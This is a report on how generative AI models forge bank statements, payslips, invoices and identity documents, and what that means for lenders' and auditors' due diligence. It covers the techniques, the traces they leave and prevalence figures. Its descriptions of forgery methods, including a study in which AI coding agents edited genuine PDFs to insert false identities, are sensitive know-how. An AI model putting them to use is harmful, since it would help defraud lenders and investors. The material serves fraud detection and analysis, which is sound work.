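# AI-forged financial and business documents and the future of due diligence

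## Why lenders and investors rely on documents

Due diligence is the checking that a lender or investor does before committing money and while it is at risk. Much of it consists of reading documents such as bank statements, payslips, invoices, audit reports and identity documents, which the party who wants the money usually supplies. The relevant facts are in records kept by third parties, such as a bank's ledger or an employer's payroll, and asking the applicant for a copy has long been the cheapest way to see those records.

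Applicants have always been able to falsify the copies of documents they submit. Generative models, the AI systems that produce text and images on request, have made that easier. An AI-made forgery is either a false document that a model created from scratch or a genuine document that someone altered with a model's help. The damage these forgeries can do depends on what lenders and investors have relied on documents for.

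### Five documents, three kinds of deal

| Document | Issuer | What the reader hopes to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | A government | The applicant exists and is the person applying |
| Payslip | The employer or its payroll firm | The applicant has this job and earns this much |
| Bank statement | The bank | The money is there, and came and went as shown |
| Invoice | The seller, often the applicant itself | A customer owes the business this sum |
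| Audit report | An outside audit firm | An independent accountant has examined the accounts and given an opinion on them |

Consumer lenders start by checking the borrower's identity. Financial firms must make these "know your customer" (KYC) checks on their clients. The global rule comes from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The rule, published by the task force's Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, as *Recommendation 10*, requires firms to verify identity with "reliable, independent source documents, data or information". For a corporate client, the firm must also find out who ultimately owns the company.

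Lenders use payslips and bank statements at the next stage, when they decide whether to lend and how much. Many of the rules for US home loans come from Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from lenders and sets conditions on the evidence behind each one. Its *Standards for Employment and Income Documentation* (2026) requires the latest payslip to be dated no more than 30 days before the application and to show earnings for the year so far. The information must come from a third party such as the payroll department, but the borrower may download the payslip and pass it to the lender.

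Fannie Mae's *Verification of Deposits and Assets* (2022) accepts bank statements as evidence that the borrower has the money for the down payment, closing costs and any reserves. For a purchase, the statements must cover two full months and list every deposit and withdrawal, which makes it harder to pass off a recent loan as savings. A downloaded statement must identify the bank and the source of the information, for example in a banner at the top of the page. Anyone who can edit the rest of the page can also edit that banner.

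Both sets of rules also allow source verification, which means getting a fact from the institution that holds the record, through a channel the applicant does not control. The lender can send the bank a form to fill in and return directly, or ask the employer to confirm the job and the pay. Fannie Mae lets the lender choose between source verification and the borrower's copies.

Business loans often involve another kind of evidence, the invoice, which is the usual evidence for a receivable (money that a customer owes a business). Some lenders lend against receivables and cap the loan based on a pool of eligible receivables or other assets, called the borrowing base. The standard US description is *Accounts Receivable and Inventory Financing* (2000), a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Banks usually advance 70 to 80 percent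 of eligible receivables. They normally leave out invoices that are too old (over 90 days, where customers have 30 days to pay) and debts from companies affiliated with the borrower, which the OCC notes can raise the potential for fraud.

A hypothetical wholesaler with $1 million of invoices, $200,000 of them too old to count, could borrow $600,000 at an advance rate of 75 percent. The limit changes as customers pay and new invoices go out, and in the most closely controlled loans it changes every day. The borrower therefore keeps sending documents for the life of the loan, so false ones remain a risk after approval. Lenders of this kind send their own auditors to inspect the borrower's books. In looser arrangements, the auditors visit only occasionally, and between visits the lender relies on an officer of the borrowing company to certify the figures periodically.

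An equity investor buys a share of a company and usually has no collateral to fall back on, so the investor relies more on the company's accounts. The investor typically reads the audit report after agreeing outline terms and before paying, then gets a new one each year. Many young companies have no audit, so investors use bank statements and customer invoices instead. KYC checks on the founders and owners happen around the time of the first review. Lenders also read audit reports. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the auditing standards that many countries use, addressed its 2026 survey of users of accounts to investors, analysts, lenders and other creditors.

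The audit report differs from the other four documents because it is partly based on them. An auditor forms an opinion by examining, among other things, invoices and statements that the audited company provides. If one of those is forged and the auditor misses it, the investor receives a genuine audit report that is wrong.

### Origin, alteration and truth

That case shows that asking whether a document is real is too blunt, because it combines three questions: whether the named issuer produced it, whether anyone has changed it since, and whether its contents are true. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others.

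Suppose the wholesaler above uses its accounting software to issue a $100,000 invoice to a real customer for goods the customer never ordered. At a 75 percent advance rate, the wholesaler can now borrow another $75,000, without having used generative AI. Even a perfect forgery detector would find nothing wrong with the invoice, because the wholesaler did issue it and nobody has altered it. Only the customer, or a record of the delivery or payment, could have exposed the lie. Conversely, if an employee loses a payslip and recreates it with the correct figures, the new payslip is accurate even though the employer didn't issue it.

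*ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), the IAASB's auditing standard on fraud, distinguishes a document's authenticity from its truth. Authenticity concerns whether the source really generated the information, had the authority to do so, and whether anyone has inappropriately altered it. The standard does not require procedures designed specifically to find fakes, but an auditor who finds reason to doubt a document must investigate, and the suggested steps include confirming directly with the third party. Some of the standard's examples of suspicious signs concern appearance, such as unexpected logos or a change of font. Others, such as duplicated serial numbers, implausible prices or a file last edited after its supposed completion date, have little to do with how the page looks, so a forger with a good image model could still get them wrong.

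People in auditing still disagree about how readily to accept a document as genuine. The old fraud standard said that, absent reason to think otherwise, "the auditor may accept records and documents as genuine". The IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) explains that the board deleted this sentence to avoid undermining the duty to investigate. The revised standard applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions*, accounting firms generally worried that the deletion would seem to create a new duty to authenticate everything. Regulators generally thought it did not go far enough, since the same principle remains in ISA 200, the standard that governs audits in general.

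The regulators seem to be winning. In April the Public Interest Oversight Board, which monitors the IAASB's work, noted that several major scandals had involved auditor failures involving falsified documents. It welcomed the IAASB's intention to remove the sentence from ISA 200 too and replace it with an expectation that auditors do some work on authenticity (PIOB, 2026). In August the IAASB (2026) opened a consultation on proposed revisions to its audit evidence standards.

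IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish edition of the standard on audit evidence, rates evidence from independent outside sources above evidence from inside the company, evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence that arrives indirectly, and originals above photocopies and scans. The standard treats these rankings as generalisations with important exceptions, such as when an independent source doesn't know the answer. Under the standard, a document can also establish that an asset exists without establishing who owns it or what it is worth. A bank statement that the borrower downloaded and forwarded ranks low because, although it came from an independent source, it reached the reader through the borrower, who has a reason to change it.

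### What a document is worth as evidence

A document is informative to the extent that honest applicants can produce it more easily than dishonest ones. If everyone can produce it, the lender learns nothing from seeing it. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which here is the chance that an honest applicant produces a passable document divided by the chance that a dishonest one does. Multiplying the odds that an applicant is honest by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the document.

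In this invented example, 950 of 1,000 loan applicants are honest and 50 (5 percent) are dishonest, meaning they would not qualify on their true finances. Every honest applicant can supply a passable bank statement, and 10 percent of the dishonest ones can forge one. So 955 applicants have passable statements, and 5 of them, about 0.5 percent, are dishonest. Honest applicants are 10 times as likely as dishonest ones to have a passable statement (a likelihood ratio of 10), so a passable statement raises the odds that an applicant is honest from 19:1 to 190:1.

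Now suppose that 90 percent of the dishonest applicants can produce a passable statement. Of the 995 passable statements, 45 come from dishonest applicants, and the likelihood ratio has dropped to about 1.1. Reading the statements lowers the lender's estimate of how many are dishonest only slightly, from 5 percent of all applicants to about 4.5 percent of those who pass.

Whether that matters depends on what a bad loan costs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each loan is for $10,000, an honest borrower brings in $300 of profit, and a dishonest one costs the lender $6,000. With 5 dishonest borrowers the lender makes $255,000, and with 45 it makes $15,000. If it had asked for no statements and lent to all 1,000 applicants, it would have lost $15,000. When margins are thin, a small rise in the share of bad borrowers can use up nearly all the profit, and even a document that screens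 out few of them may be worth requiring.

The example leaves out the honest people whom any check for forgeries will also stop. The false positive rate is the share of genuine documents that a check wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged document is forged depends on this rate and on the base rate, which is the share of forgeries among all the documents received. Suppose a hypothetical check catches 90 percent of forgeries and has a false positive rate of 4 percent. If 50 of 1,000 documents are forgeries, it flags 45 of them along with 38 genuine documents. If only 50 of 10,000 are forgeries, the check is just as accurate, but it flags 45 forgeries and 398 genuine documents, so about nine in ten flagged documents come from honest applicants.

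Easier forgery makes a document weaker evidence, because dishonest applicants can produce it with less effort while honest ones need as much as before. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when content costs almost nothing to produce, buyers will pay more for output with credible provenance. For a document, that means verifiable information about who issued it and whether it has changed since. Marks of provenance keep their value only if they remain hard to fake. For lenders, this favours evidence that is hard to fake however skilled the forger is with images, such as an answer that comes straight from the bank.

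### The argument against papers supplied by the applicant

Put these pieces together and there is a simple case for giving up on applicant-supplied documents:

1. Forging a convincing financial document has become cheap.
2. Inspection cannot separate the forgeries from genuine papers.
3. Fraudsters are using the new tools.
4. Therefore papers supplied by the applicant should no longer count as proof.

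*Five questions for bank boards to ask about lending fraud*, by the consultancy EY, describes hard-to-detect fake payslips, bank statements and identity documents in Australian mortgage lending. It links them to organised crime and concludes that traditional document-based controls are "no longer sufficient". EY has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it advises banks on these problems, though that doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

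The claim that forgery has become cheaper and easier is probably the least controversial. According to *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026), work that used to take specialist skill now takes a prompt, a template or a paid service, and a forger can keep trying until the output looks right. EY points out that ordinary borrowers with real jobs and accounts can now also alter a payslip to qualify for a bigger loan. In the example, the share of dishonest applicants may therefore rise along with their success rate.

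The claim about inspection is less clear, partly because "inspection" covers several activities. These include examining fonts and pixels, and checking that the balances on a statement add up or that the salary deposits match the payslip. A forgery could look authentic but contain numbers that don't add up, so the evidence on how well people and software do has to be assessed separately for each activity.

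*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) reports that underground sellers of fake IDs appear to rely mainly on ready-made templates and conventional image editing, with generative AI in a limited supporting role. The paper was written in January 2026, and habits may have changed since. If the finding still holds, it weakens the claim that AI is behind the problem, at least for identity papers. It does not make the documents more reliable, because a lender fooled by a template loses just as much as one fooled by a model. If template forgeries were already good enough to fool lenders, the papers were poor evidence before generative models arrived, and the case against relying on them could hold even if AI is not the main cause.

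Much also depends on what "count as proof" means. On a strong reading, lenders should stop giving applicants' documents any weight, and the three premises don't support that. A document with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 provides almost no evidence, but even a false one commits the applicant to specific figures that the lender can check later. On a weaker reading, no one should release money based on such a document alone. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) takes a similar view, that the rigor of verification should match the decision at stake. Its examples all involve checking a document against another source, as when accounting staff compare a screenshot of a transfer with the ledger, or a lawyer compares an image of a contract with the signed original. EY's own recommendations don't support the strong reading either, since they keep document checks, with better tamper detection, alongside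 data from other sources.

The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that the lender can get better evidence at a tolerable cost. This may be easy for a salaried borrower with an account at a large bank. For someone paid in cash, or a company whose customers don't answer letters, the applicant's own papers might be most of the available evidence, and refusing to count them amounts to refusing the loan.

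## How generative models forge documents

Generative models can help forge a convincing financial document in four ways. A model can generate an image of the whole document, or replace one field in an image of a genuine one (inpainting). An AI agent, a model that can operate software by itself, can change the text in a genuine PDF. A model can also write the emails, websites and reference letters that make a false document believable. Each technique leaves different traces, so a check that catches one may miss another.

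### Drawing a whole document

An image model learns from a huge number of pictures which shapes, colours and textures go together, then produces a new picture to match a written description or a sample. The new picture can have the layout, lettering and creased paper of a receipt for a purchase that never happened.

In 2024, correcting one wrong element in a generated document usually meant generating the whole document again, so forgers generated separate parts, such as a portrait, a signature or a paper texture, and combined them (Lemonnier, 2024, *A New Generation of Fake Documents Is Outrunning Conventional Anti-Fraud Capabilities*). Lemonnier worked for Resistant AI, which sells document-checking software. OpenAI then added an image generator to GPT-4o, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* showed fake bank transfers, degree certificates and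 prescriptions that anyone could produce in seconds. That generator is now several versions old, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a safety report for ChatGPT Images 2.6.

The early results had flaws that a careful reader could spot. *IDSPACE* (2026) gave two OpenAI models a sample identity card to imitate. GPT-4o left the old expiry date in place, while GPT-Image-1 changed all the personal details, but neither model returned an image with the same dimensions as the sample. Other traces are statistical patterns in the pixels that only software can detect. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports that images from the later GPT-Image-2 contain fewer of these patterns, which makes older detectors less reliable, although a newly built detector still reached 95.77 percent accuracy on a benchmark for that model.

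Banks generally issue statements as PDF files containing real text, and a generated image of a statement lacks that internal structure. If the bank offers a download and the applicant sends only a picture, the lender can ask for the original file.

### Why the sums came out wrong

*ImagenWorld* (2026), a test of image models on everyday tasks, lists receipt totals that don't match the items among the models' frequent mistakes. These errors occur because an image model draws a total as it draws a logo, by producing shapes that suit their surroundings, without adding up the prices. Below items costing $4.50, $12.25 and $3.10, it might draw $21.85, which looks as plausible as the correct $19.85. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation for wrong sums in receipts whose text a language model wrote before an image model drew them.

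A total in a forged document can be wrong because the model miscalculated it or because it copied the number incorrectly onto the page. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (Hong and Zhou, 2026) measured both skills. In the copying test, models had to reproduce passages of 64 to 512 words as an image. GPT-Image-1.5, at its medium quality setting, got about 9 percent of the characters wrong, and GPT-Image-2 about 5 percent. In the calculation test, models had to draw worked solutions to 500 competition-style maths problems. GPT-Image-1.5 reached the right answer in 52 percent of them and GPT-Image-2 in 73 percent, while GPT-5.2, answering in ordinary text, managed 93 percent. The wrong steps in the drawn solutions were often perfectly legible.

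Adding up a receipt is much easier than competition maths, so these scores probably understate how well a recent model can total one. A bank statement is harder to keep consistent because each running balance depends on the one before. If a model miscopied around 5 percent of digits, a full page would contain several contradictions.

Newer systems address the problem more directly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a mode in which the system reasons and uses other tools before it draws, and Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* adds that the system can verify its own output. A system that has already calculated the total only has to copy it into the image. Wrong sums will probably expose a shrinking share of forgeries, though adding up a column takes so little effort that lenders have no reason to stop checking.

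### Replacing one field

Inpainting suits a forger who wants to change one detail on a genuine document, such as a salary or a date. The model generates new pixels for that region, matching the surrounding typeface, colour and background. *AIForge-Doc* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that each edit costs about one cent and takes under a second. Conventional editing often left visible or measurable seams, for example where a pasted patch had a different compression pattern from the rest of the image, but inpainting leaves no obvious ones.

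The traces that detection software can find depend on how much of the image the AI tool rewrites. Some tools insert only the new patch into the original, while others redraw the whole image even when only one number changes. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues) reports that forensic methods can locate a patch inserted into an otherwise original image but struggle to locate the change in a fully redrawn one. Other methods can recognise the redrawn image as synthetic but cannot locate the altered part. A lender relying on them would know that a payslip image is synthetic but not whether the salary is false. These methods might also flag a blurry photo that an honest applicant had cleaned up with an AI tool.

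Editing models also make cruder mistakes. *ImagenWorld* found that some returned the original unchanged, while others produced a completely new picture when asked for a small edit. This too is improving. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports more consistent edits that keep more of the original's details.

In one recent test, models' accuracy at forging text still depended heavily on the language. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a July survey of research on forged identity documents, includes 200 attempts to inpaint text on identity cards. The models produced correct characters in 98 percent of English fields, 12 percent of Chinese ones and 6 percent of Bengali ones. Malformed characters are therefore a useful sign of forgery on some countries' documents but almost useless on others. Engadget reports that ChatGPT Images 2.0 handles non-Latin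 text better, so this sign may not last either.

Contradictions with the rest of the paperwork are harder to hide. A raised monthly salary no longer matches the tax deducted, the year-to-date earnings or the deposits on the bank statement unless the forger changes those too.

### Editing the PDF itself

A PDF file usually stores text as text, with instructions for its position and font, so software can change a name or a number without redrawing the page. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026), Ren, Shen and colleagues had AI coding agents do this to 47 genuine documents from 12 banks, brokerages, card issuers, employers and payroll providers. The agents tried to make three versions of each document, each with a different invented identity. Some edits failed, leaving 134 forged files. The edits kept the issuers' fonts and layouts without generating an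 image that a pixel detector could examine.

The forgeries did contain mistakes. An account number ended in different digits in two parts of the same statement, a tax number differed between forms for the same applicant, and the original holder's name survived in the bookmarks of some payslips. Experienced reviewers raised a concern that traced back to a real edit in only about one in ten judgements. The researchers knew about the mismatches and left them in, and a more careful forger might not make them. But the researchers changed only identities, never amounts or balances, and altered amounts would have had to add up. The team works for Scam.ai, which sells fraud detection, though it published the traces its own method left.

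Forgery can also leave traces in the file's technical records. An editing program may leave its name there, add a font that the issuer never uses, record a modification date or append a second saved version of the document. El Jakani, Rhazi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* that none of these traces proves forgery on its own. Some issuers add a second version themselves when they sign the file.

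In one test, software learned from genuine files what each issuer's documents normally contain. It then flagged all 300 of the cruder forgeries and none of 60 genuine documents, but missed all 60 of the most careful edits. Without this information, it gave every document the same score. The test used artificial sick-leave certificates from two invented issuers, so the absence of false alarms may not carry over to real bank statements, whose issuers sometimes change their software.

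A lender who accepts a scan, printout or photograph loses all of this evidence, because none of them carries the original file's records.

### Surrounding a false document with support

A reviewer who doubts a payslip may look up the employer, write to the contact address or ask for a reference. Language models make it easy for a forger to prepare for these checks, for example with a website for an employer that doesn't exist or a fluent reply from its supposed personnel department. Researchers seem to have studied this much less than forged images, so its importance is harder to judge.

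Inspecting the text is unlikely to expose a forgery. A reference letter has no security printing, and a false one can be as well written as a true one. Even a perfect detector of AI writing would be of little use, because honest employers also use language models to write letters. The useful evidence is what the forger can't simply write, such as the age of the web address, an entry in the company register, or a phone number that the lender found independently, since the number printed on a payslip may lead to the forger.

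Lemonnier raised a related worry in 2024, that forgers would fill generated documents with real people's details from data leaks, so that checking the name and number against a database would produce a match. He concluded that firms must examine the document itself. His employer sells that kind of examination. But a match shows only that such a person exists. To find out whether the applicant is that person and whether the account holds the money, a firm has to ask someone with access to the record, such as the bank, and leaked data does not let a forger answer for the bank.

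### Compared with photo editing and templates

Before generative models, fraudsters had two well-established ways to forge documents. They could alter an image by hand in photo-editing software, or they could fill in a ready-made copy of an issuer's layout, which is known as template forgery.

| Method | Cost of one more fake | Skill | Scale | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo editing by hand | Hours of work for a good one | High | One at a time | Seams, mismatched fonts |
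| Template forgery | Low once the template exists | High to make the template, low to fill it in | Hundreds in a batch | Many fakes share a layout and background |
| Whole image from a model | Seconds | Low | Large, and each fake can differ | Pixel patterns, wrong details, no issuer's file |
| Inpainting | About a cent | Low to moderate | Large | Contradicts other fields and documents |
| PDF edit by an agent | Not measured | Low for the user once the tool exists | Large | Mismatched identifiers, traces in the file |

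Generative models clearly cost less than manual editing, but their cost advantage over templates is smaller than it first appears. A template takes skill to make, but each further copy is nearly free, and services such as OnlyFake already let customers order fake identity documents by the hundred. Das and colleagues report that a buyer paid roughly $15 per document, but this purchase price can't be compared directly with a one-cent production cost.

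The difference should be largest for unusual documents. A forger can sell a template of a big bank's statement hundreds of times, but a template of a small credit union's may never sell enough to justify the work. A model that can alter any genuine statement needs no template, so forgers can also fake statements from obscure issuers, whose real statements a reviewer is least likely to have seen.

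The samples that Vinogradov examined from VerifTools, another underground seller, used a fixed set of templates and a few backgrounds. A lender can look for that repetition across applications, but a generative model can produce a different background every time.

Even if detection stays equally good, more attempts mean more successful forgeries, as The Decoder notes. A check that stops 90 percent of forgeries lets through 10 out of 100 attempts and 100 out of 1,000. The Decoder expects the most trouble where checks are cursory, for example with small compensation claims or rental payment histories.

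### Identity documents

Passports and identity cards are the hardest of these documents to copy, because issuers build in physical features such as microscopic print, engraved portraits, holograms and inks that change with the angle of the light. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, published in January 2026, Alexander Vinogradov tested how well publicly available image models, including Stable Diffusion, Flux, Qwen and Nano Banana, imitate them without special training. He had the models create documents from a description, place a blank document in a realistic photo, insert a new portrait and add text, and then inspected the results as a forensic examiner would.

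The models got the layout and colours roughly right. They smoothed away fine security patterns, made tiny print unreadable and produced portraits that looked like digital photographs, whereas those on real cards are made of engraving or ink dots. Several put bears on Californian driving licences, presumably because the state flag has one. When Vinogradov changed only the portrait, the texture of the rest of the card often changed too. He concluded that the risk of fakes reaching forensic-level authenticity "may be overestimated".

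That conclusion is narrow, because Vinogradov selected illustrative examples without counting successes and didn't submit the fakes to any working verification service. He also warns that blur, compression and poor light hide the details that revealed the fakes. Many remote checks rely only on a phone photo, so a fake that fails under a magnifying glass may still pass. Singapore's financial regulator has suggested asking applicants for a short video of the document as they tilt it. This restores some of the missing evidence, because a hologram should change as it moves.

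How the fake reaches the checker also matters. Das and colleagues distinguish three threats:

- **A fake held up to a camera.** The applicant shows a printed card or a screen to a real camera. The photograph may then contain printing dots, or the wavy interference pattern that appears when a camera photographs a screen.
- **An injected image.** The attacker sends a prepared image into the system in place of what a camera would have captured. Nothing passes in front of a lens, so there are no printing dots or screen patterns to find. The picture may still have blurred edges or uneven noise around an altered area.
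- **A generated document.** A model builds the whole card from knowledge of the layout, with no genuine card underneath. A checker can look at whether the fields agree with each other and with the issuer's rules.

The categories overlap because an attacker can either print a generated document and hold it up or inject it directly. A detector that looks for signs of printing might catch the printed version and miss the injected one, even though the design is identical.

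The survey's own experiment suggests that imperfect fakes can still cause trouble. Das and colleagues used generative editing to make 140 false cards, printed them on plastic and photographed them with four devices. They tested nine publicly available detectors and general-purpose models on these images and 136 images of genuine documents. When set to let through only 1 percent of the fakes, all nine rejected more than 70 percent of the genuine documents. The sample was small, and the test covered neither commercial verification services nor the newest AI models. The result still weakens any reassurance from Vinogradov's findings, because the missing security detail protects a lender only if the lender's system can detect that it is missing.

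Image models have also improved since January. In April, OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0, which renders dense text better and follows instructions more closely. These changes address some of the failures Vinogradov saw. Better text does not by itself reproduce engraving or a hologram, so the forensic part of his conclusion may well hold for longer. Those physical features protect a bank branch that handles the card more than an app that receives a picture of it.

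## How common AI-made forgeries are

Nobody knows what share of the documents lenders receive are AI-made forgeries, because lenders don't detect the successful ones. Published figures measure things that are easier to observe, such as documents flagged by software, people who say they used AI on their paperwork, or loans that an agency considers suspect. The highest figure is more than a hundred times the lowest, mostly because they measure different things and are shares of different totals.

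### Flags at one document-checking company

The most informative numbers come from Inscribe, which sells document-checking software to banks, credit unions and other lenders in the United States. The company's founders published *2026 State of Document Fraud* (Burke and Burke, 2026) in January, drawing on millions of documents that the software had processed, and added newer figures in July. Some of their figures are shares of flagged documents and others are shares of all documents, so the table gives both.

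| What the software flagged | Share of flags | Share of all documents |
|---|---|---|
| Any sign of forgery, 2025 | 100% | About 6% |
| Template forgeries, 2025 | About 20% | About 1.2% |
| Wholly generated documents, 2025 | Under 5% | Under 0.3% |
| Wholly generated documents, each month since April 2026 | Above 1.7%, if the total stayed at 6% | Above 0.1% |
| AI-edited documents | Not counted | Not counted |

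In a batch of 10,000 documents, the software would flag about 600 and label at least 10 of them as wholly generated by AI. Inscribe benefits from alarm about forgery, and it prominently advertises the 6 percent flag rate and the growth in AI forgery. The small AI share is more believable because it weakens the company's sales pitch.

The template figures are hard to reconcile. Burke and Burke say that template forgery ran at two to three times the volume of AI-generated forgery in the first half of 2026. If templates still made up 1.2 percent of all documents, as in 2025, wholly generated forgeries must have reached 0.4 to 0.6 percent. If wholly generated forgeries were barely above 0.1 percent, template forgery must have fallen by at least three quarters. The two comparisons may instead count templates differently.

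Bank statements made up 23.7 percent of the documents flagged as AI-generated, and invoices and payslips 13.9 percent each. These shares don't show which type of document is most likely to be forged, since lenders may receive more bank statements than anything else. Burke and Burke conclude that forgers target invoices at the same rate as payslips, but that follows only if lenders receive equal numbers of the two.

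The missing figure for AI-edited documents matters most. Inscribe analyst Lara (2026) writes in *What does AI-generated document fraud look like in 2026?* that the company can detect both AI-edited and wholly generated documents, but Burke (2026) writes in *What happens when AI document fraud goes undetected?* that it cannot yet measure the split between them. Both can be true, because software may detect that a balance was changed without identifying the tool used. Some of the 600 flagged documents may therefore be AI-edited. Excluding the 120 templates and 10 wholly generated documents, the number could be anywhere from zero to about 470. Lara and Burke both consider edited documents harder to catch, so more of them are probably among the 9,400 that passed.

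### Why the count rose fourfold

Lara reports that the monthly number of flags for AI-generated documents quadrupled between June 2025 and May 2026. At least part of that growth is probably real, since image models improved a great deal over the same months, but other things also raised the count.

The fourfold figure is a count of documents, so it would rise if Inscribe gained customers, even if people forged no more often. The share of all documents is a better guide, and it seems to have grown more slowly. It first reached 0.1 percent in November 2025 but has stayed above that level only since April 2026. Lara adds that the months since January ran higher than the same months a year earlier, but the detector started only in April 2025, so it has no 2025 figures for January to March.

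Changes to the detector also affected the count. Flags dipped in August and September 2025, which Burke and Burke attribute partly to a change in the metadata that generative tools left in their files, which made the detector miss more of them. New detectors came later in the year, and flags rose again. Burke also describes a ring that circulated fake statements from one national bank. Thirty-nine of them cleared the checks before anyone spotted the pattern. Inscribe then added a detector aimed at the ring, which stopped 43 more in its first week. A chart of flags would show a sudden rise that week, although the ring was already active.

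Richard Atkinson, who heads fraud and identity work at the credit bureau Experian in Australia and New Zealand, said the increase in forgeries had "a really tight correlation" with the release of Google's Nano Banana Pro image model in November 2025 (Tchetchenian, 2026, *Experian's fraud chief says AI documents 'near impossible' to detect*). Inscribe's share first reached 0.1 percent in the same month. The matching dates are suggestive, but Inscribe was adding detectors at about that time, and Experian also sells fraud checks.

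Burke and Burke project that AI-generated forgeries could roughly match template forgeries by the end of 2026, in the steeper of two scenarios. If the number of AI-generated forgeries kept quadrupling every 11 months, it would grow about 2.4-fold between May and December. That would close a twofold gap but not a threefold one, and only if template forgeries did not increase. In 2025, template forgeries rose from 1 in 14 flags to 1 in 5.

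### From flags to forgeries

A flag rate differs from the true rate of forgery in two ways, because software misses some forgeries and wrongly flags some genuine documents. If *f* is the share of documents flagged, *s* the share of forgeries that the software catches and *e* its false positive rate, the true share of forgeries *p* is

p = (f − e) / (s − e)

Take *f* as 0.1 percent, the level that Inscribe's AI-generated flags have exceeded. The detector's accuracy in these examples is invented:

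- If it catches half of all wholly generated documents and never wrongly flags a genuine one, the true share is 0.2 percent.
- If it catches one in ten, the true share is 1 percent.
- If it catches half but also wrongly flags 1 genuine document in 2,000, the true share is back to 0.1 percent, and half of the flags are false alarms.

Because wholly generated documents are so rare, a false alarm rate of even 1 in 2,000 doubles the count. False alarms could also inflate the 6 percent total. Burke and Burke calculate that a lender with 10,000 applications a year, each with three documents, may receive over 1,800 fraudulent documents. That figure treats every flagged document as fraudulent. With a 2 percent false positive rate, nearly a third of the flagged documents would be genuine. Some of the rest would come from people who, according to the report, "fix" an old address on a utility bill without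 thinking of it as deception.

Inscribe's rates may overstate how common forgeries are across all lenders. Its customers bought a document-checking service, perhaps because they already had trouble with forgers, so the average lender may see fewer fakes. The forgeries that Inscribe's software misses have the opposite effect, making its rates too low.

### Expense receipts

Companies that check staff expense claims have reported a much higher share of AI-made documents. AppZen, which sells such software, told the Financial Times in October 2025 that AI-made receipts were about 14 percent of the fraudulent documents it saw that September, up from none a year before. That percentage leaves out genuine documents. If, hypothetically, 1 percent of all receipts were fraudulent, AI-made ones would be 0.14 percent of all receipts, close to Inscribe's rate for financial documents.

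AI forgery may still be more common among receipts than bank statements. Employees often submit photos of paper receipts, so a generated image is in the expected format, whereas a lender can ask for the bank's original PDF. The starting figure of zero may also be too low, because a company that cannot recognise AI-made receipts will record none.

The same article cites a survey by Medius, another software company, in which about 30 percent of British and American finance professionals said they had seen more falsified receipts since the launch of GPT-4o. The survey measured impressions, and people who have just read about a new kind of fraud tend to notice more of it.

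### The Australian poll

The largest figure comes from an October 2026 poll by OurTop10, an Australian research platform. The survey company PureProfile questioned 1,018 people online for it, and 18 percent said they had used AI on home loan paperwork. *Nearly one in five Australians say they used AI on loan documents* (Martin, 2026) describes the respondents as a nationally representative sample of Australians, while *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (Information Age, 2026) describes them as borrowers. The 18 percent is the rate among borrowers only if the sample was limited to them. If it covered all adults, many respondents have never applied for a mortgage, and the rate among applicants must be well above 18 percent.

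The age figures fit a sample of borrowers better than a sample of all Australian adults. According to the poll, 56 percent of Gen Z respondents (up to age 29) and 36 percent of Millennials (30 to 45) had used AI this way. About a fifth of Australian adults are Gen Z and nearly three in ten are Millennials. In a sample with those proportions, these two groups alone would bring the total to around 22 percent, even if no one over 45 had said yes. A sample of borrowers would include few people in their early twenties, so its total could be 18 percent.

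Neither article prints the survey question, but Information Age paraphrases it as asking whether respondents had used AI to create or alter documents for a home loan application or negotiation. An honest applicant who asked a chatbot to draft a letter explaining a gap in employment could truthfully say yes. Information Age notes that the findings did not separate truthful documents from false ones, though its headline uses the word "fake". Christa Malkin, a manager at the mortgage broking group AFG, similarly said in Martin (2026), *AI-altered loan documents put broker verification under scrutiny*, that a yes could cover anything from tidying a cover letter to fabricating a bank statement.

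The breakdown by document narrows this a little. Respondents could choose several types, and 10 percent chose bank statements, 9 percent employment documents, 6 percent payslips or other proof of income, and 3 percent a competing lender's rate offer. There may be innocent reasons to run a bank statement through an AI tool, such as combining several files, but they are harder to think of than innocent reasons to use one on a letter. Between 10 and 16 percent of respondents chose bank statements or proof of income, depending on how far the two groups overlap. Even if they all answered truthfully, that is the highest rate of forging financial records the poll could support.

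People who forged a payslip have a reason to deny it, which pushes the figure down. Careless or joking answers usually push it up, because most people have not forged one and so false yeses outnumber false noes. Online panels of volunteers are prone to such answers, especially from young people. In 2024 the Pew Research Center reported that 12 percent of under-30s in one such survey claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. If PureProfile used a similar panel, the 56 percent figure for Gen Z is the least reliable number in the poll.

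Australians were misstating facts on loan applications long before generative AI. Your Investment Property's *Borrowers stretching the truth in home loan applications* reports that only 72 percent of 1,228 recent borrowers surveyed by the bank UBS said their applications were completely factual and accurate. SBS's *One-third of Australians don't tell the whole truth on mortgage applications* reports that in a later UBS survey, about a third of applicants were less than fully truthful. Understating living costs on a form takes no forged document, so these numbers cannot serve as a base rate for forgery. They suggest, however, that many of the people who now turn to AI would have misstated something anyway. Research by the analytics company FICO also found that 29 percent of Australians, and 52 percent of Gen Z, considered inflating income on a mortgage application acceptable or routine.

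### Official figures

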